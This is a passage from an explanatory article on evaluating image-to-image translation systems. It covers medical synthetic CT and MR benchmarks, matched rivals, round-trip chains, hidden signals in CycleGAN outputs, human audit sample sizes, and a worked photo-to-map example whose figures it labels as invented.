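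Comparing a translated image with its paired real image reveals mismatches. *Generative Models for Medical Image Creation and Translation*, a scoping review, treats similarity between the two as necessary evidence that a translation method works. But a similarity score averaged over a whole image can miss a small, important fault. In *Similarity and quality metrics for MR image-to-image translation*, Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues (2025) applied 11 kinds of distortion to 100 brain scans and compared how different measures responded. Most similarity measures reacted too weakly when a tumor had been duplicated or removed, whereas a network that outlines tumors detected the change.

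They recommend combining several measures and adding a segmentation test, in which a network already verified to work outlines the relevant structures. They advise against PSNR because it penalizes blurring too little and is very sensitive to small shifts in position. Evaluators should therefore align each output with its reference as precisely as possible, though the alignment method still affects the result. *When Misalignment Becomes Supervision* (2026) found such effects in the evaluation of artificial CT scans, including for a system that ranked third in an international contest.

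That contest, SynthRAD2025, also tested whether the scans were suitable for planning radiotherapy. Rogowski, Terpstra and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy*. The full dataset covered 2,362 patients from five European centers, but the final scores come only from the test cases. Similarity to the real CT scan correlated strongly with the accuracy of organ outlines (0.78 to 0.79) but only moderately with the accuracy of the calculated radiation dose. The errors were concentrated at the edges of bones and air spaces and affected proton treatment more than photon treatment. The same image can therefore be adequate for one use and considerably worse for another. For scans made from magnetic resonance images, the best system's photon dose closely matched the reference at over 98% of the points tested, but its proton dose did so at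 only about 85%.

A test based on the final task can also miss flaws. In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) altered real brain scans and measured how the scores changed on a segmentation test and on general measures such as FID. Blurring the edges of tumors lowered the segmentation score from 0.948 to 0.845, while nearly all the general measures hardly changed. But when the researchers removed every scan with a rare arrangement of arteries, about a fifth of the collection, the segmentation score only fell from 0.907 to 0.904, and FID improved. The segmentation test also failed to detect the change when they gave brain tissue an unnatural contrast.

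Deo and colleagues recommend prioritizing the final task but also checking specifically for missing and invented content. Their recommendations and those of Dohmen and colleagues agree with the table. Neither set includes a test for hidden signals, because both concern the finished image rather than a return step.

### Matched rivals, chains and human judges

Matched rivals, which here differ from a correct output in a single fact, test the score itself. If a caption scores the same with and without an invented holiday in Portugal, a high score doesn't show whether the holiday happened. For activation explanations, the original scored higher than its rival only 60.2% of the time.

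Good rivals are hard to write. Denamganaï had one language model write rivals by altering explanations and another check whether the meaning had changed. The second model confirmed a change in only 48% of the rivals meant to change one claim and 75% of those meant to change four, so the main experiment used only the confirmed ones. The evaluator must also verify the original claim. The method doesn't require anyone to decide what absolute score counts as good, because guessing always wins half the comparisons.

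Chained round trips expose damage that accumulates. In DELEGATE-52, models with similar scores after the first round trip diverged over later ones. Laban and colleagues also found that alternating different edits caused more damage than repeating the same one. Varying the steps is more likely to reveal errors that cancel out, because an error that one return step reverses may disrupt the next edit. But a model that copies its input, a system that swaps lakes and parks, or a hidden code that restores the input exactly can score as well after ten round trips as after one.

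People can find any visible fault if they have the input and know the target form, but it matters what question they are asked. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Jensen and colleagues in which three readers examined CT scans of the liver. The readers gave AI-reconstructed images a slightly higher average quality rating than conventional ones (3.6 versus 3.4 out of 5) but found fewer of the 161 tumors in them (84.5% versus 98.8%). The AI images were also taken with less radiation, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the lower dose. It still shows that evaluators should ask people to find or count something, not only to rate how good an image looks.

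### A return that is too accurate

In a many-to-one task, a very accurate return is a warning sign. Suppose that a gray patch on a street map is equally likely to represent a dark roof, with a pixel value of 100, or a light one, with a value of 140. Given only the gray patch, a return map will be off by 20 on average, whatever value between 100 and 140 it outputs. If a system's returned roofs are off by only 2, it must have more information than a correct street map contains.

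The limit for a real dataset is unknown, but an evaluator can estimate it from true pairs. The procedure is to train a model H to turn real street maps into photographs, then measure its error on real maps of places it has not trained on:

$$e_{\text{limit}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|H(y) - x\|_1, \qquad e_{\text{round trip}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1$$

Bashkirova and colleagues state that if a model translates a photograph into a map and back without storing extra information in the map, the reconstructed photograph should have about the same error as one generated from the real map. If the round-trip error is well below that, the generated maps probably contain information that real maps lack.

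A weak H makes the limit too high, so a system that takes no shortcut looks suspicious. H should therefore be at least as powerful as F and be trained to minimize the same error that the score measures. A model such as pix2pix, which is also trained to make its photographs realistic, may lose some accuracy and set the limit too high. If the training and test photographs overlap, H can memorize rooftops and make the limit too low.

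A quicker version, which needs no new model, is to give F the real maps and compare its error with its error on generated maps. A much larger error on real maps suggests a hidden signal in the generated ones. Some difference is normal, though, because CycleGAN trains F to produce plausible photographs from real maps, not to match the actual place.

The same reasoning works for captions. If a caption mentions only "a red car" and the new image shows the same license plate as the original, the image generator must be using something besides the caption, such as a memory of the photograph.

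A suspiciously accurate round-trip reconstruction suggests that the intermediate output carries extra information, but it doesn't show where. The system might have drawn every tree visibly, which a person would notice, or hidden the trees in faint noise, which perturbing the output would reveal. Checking for suspicious accuracy is useless in one-to-one tasks, because a correct output can contain enough information to reconstruct the input exactly.

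An inaccurate reconstruction does not rule out a bad translation either. Bashkirova and colleagues describe a white and green truck unlike any in the training images. A CycleGAN trained with their guess discriminator labeled the green parts as vegetation and the white parts as building, yet the reconstructed frame looked roughly like a truck. The incorrect labels may have been enough to produce this rough copy without a hidden signal. Comparing the label map with the correct one would reveal the mistake.

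### Evaluating a photo-to-map system

Suppose a developer has trained a CycleGAN to draw street maps and has 1,500 other photographs with correct maps. (The figures in this example are invented.) The developer splits these pairs by neighborhood, so that adjoining photographs stay in the same group, and uses 1,000 to train H, 250 for development, and 250 only for the final test.

The developer first checks the form of the output. Nearly all pixels are close to a standard map color and the maps look nothing like photographs, so the system isn't copying. It also helps to compare the system with a trivial baseline. The SynthRAD2025 organizers used a body filled entirely with water and excluded systems that didn't beat it on image similarity. For street maps, the equivalent is a single map with the most common color at each position.

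The developer next compares the system's maps with the 250 correct development maps. Overall, 87% of the pixels have the right label, even though the system has labeled almost every lake as a park and almost every park as a lake. Lakes and parks together cover only 8% of the area, so a system that labels 95% of the remaining pixels correctly still reaches 87%. The developer would have missed the swap without separate results for each type of object.

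The round trip has an average error of 9 levels out of 256, while H has an error of 24 on real maps, which suggests that the generated maps contain a hidden signal. When the developer adds noise of about 3 levels to the generated maps, the round-trip error rises from 9 to 31. The same noise on real maps changes the returned photographs by only 2 levels, so it is unlikely that the error rises because H is sensitive to noise in general.

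The developer then paints 20 new lakes onto generated maps, and the return map draws grass for 18 of them, which confirms the swap. H can also serve as the independent inverse because it was trained on real pairs. Given the generated maps, it draws parks where the original photographs have lakes.

Training with noise should reduce the hidden signal but would not fix the swap, so the developer also adds some labeled pairs to the training data. The developer repeats the tests on the development maps until the results are satisfactory, then runs the final version on the 250 locked pairs.

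The last step is a human audit. It needs no reference maps, so it can use new photographs from the area where people will use the system. Before the audit begins, the developer defines what counts as a fault, such as a missing or invented road, building or body of water above a certain size. Reviewers then compare each photograph with its generated map. They don't see the photograph reconstructed from the map, because an accurate reconstruction could make a bad map seem trustworthy.

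If 5% of outputs contain a fault, the chance that a random sample of 59 includes at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95$$

In general, for a fault rate p and a desired chance c of finding at least one, the sample size is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a fault rate of 1%, a 95% chance requires 299 outputs.

The formula is correct only if reviewers notice every fault. The developer can check whether they do by mixing in some correct maps and some with deliberate errors. If reviewers find only 80% of the deliberate errors, a true fault rate of 5% looks like 4%, and the sample has to grow from 59 to 74.

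An audit of 59 outputs that finds no faults supports the claim that fewer than 5% of the system's outputs have one, assuming that reviewers miss none. If the audit finds one fault, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.04% to 9%. A random sample of this size is also a weak test of rare features. If highways appear in 2% of the photographs, a sample of 59 will include only about one, so the developer should review a separate sample of highway photographs.

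### Costs and the final measure

Disturbing the output and checking its form require only extra runs of existing models, so a developer can repeat both tests for every new version. Visible edits take a few minutes each. An independent inverse requires another training run and, preferably, true pairs. A chain of ten round trips takes 20 model calls per item, compared with two for a single round trip. Matched rivals are easy to generate but take much more work to verify.

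Paired references vary most in how much work they require. Correct street maps already exist for many places, but every reference translation needs a translator. At three minutes per map, one reviewer could finish the audit of 59 outputs in about three hours. Medical experts are more expensive. Delfino and colleagues note that testing images on a diagnostic task requires researchers to coordinate experts and establish the correct answers, and that the results may not apply to other tasks or scanner settings. Deo and colleagues add that experts disagree and cannot review every version of a model. It therefore makes sense to use the tests that need little human work throughout development and save most of the human effort for the version that people will use.

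A score used to train a system should not also be its final measure, because training can strengthen any fault that the score doesn't penalize. Delfino and colleagues warn that networks trained to improve a standard image-quality measure may give little weight to features that a doctor needs for a diagnosis. Dohmen and colleagues consider well-chosen measures useful for training and selecting models, but as preparation for validation by human readers.

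The same problem can affect the tests in the table, as it did when systems trained with noise were evaluated with the noise test. If a developer adds the error of an independent inverse to the training loss, the forward map can learn to exploit that inverse's peculiarities, and the inverse is no longer independent. Laban and colleagues suggest training document editors with a combined reward for following instructions and preserving content. This would reduce the reward for copying, but the final test would then need a measure outside that reward.

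Choosing between versions is a mild form of training, because a developer who picks the best of 50 versions by one score will tend to favor those that benefit from the score's weaknesses. The locked pairs should therefore be used only once. If the final test leads to further changes, the next version needs new locked pairs and a new audit sample.
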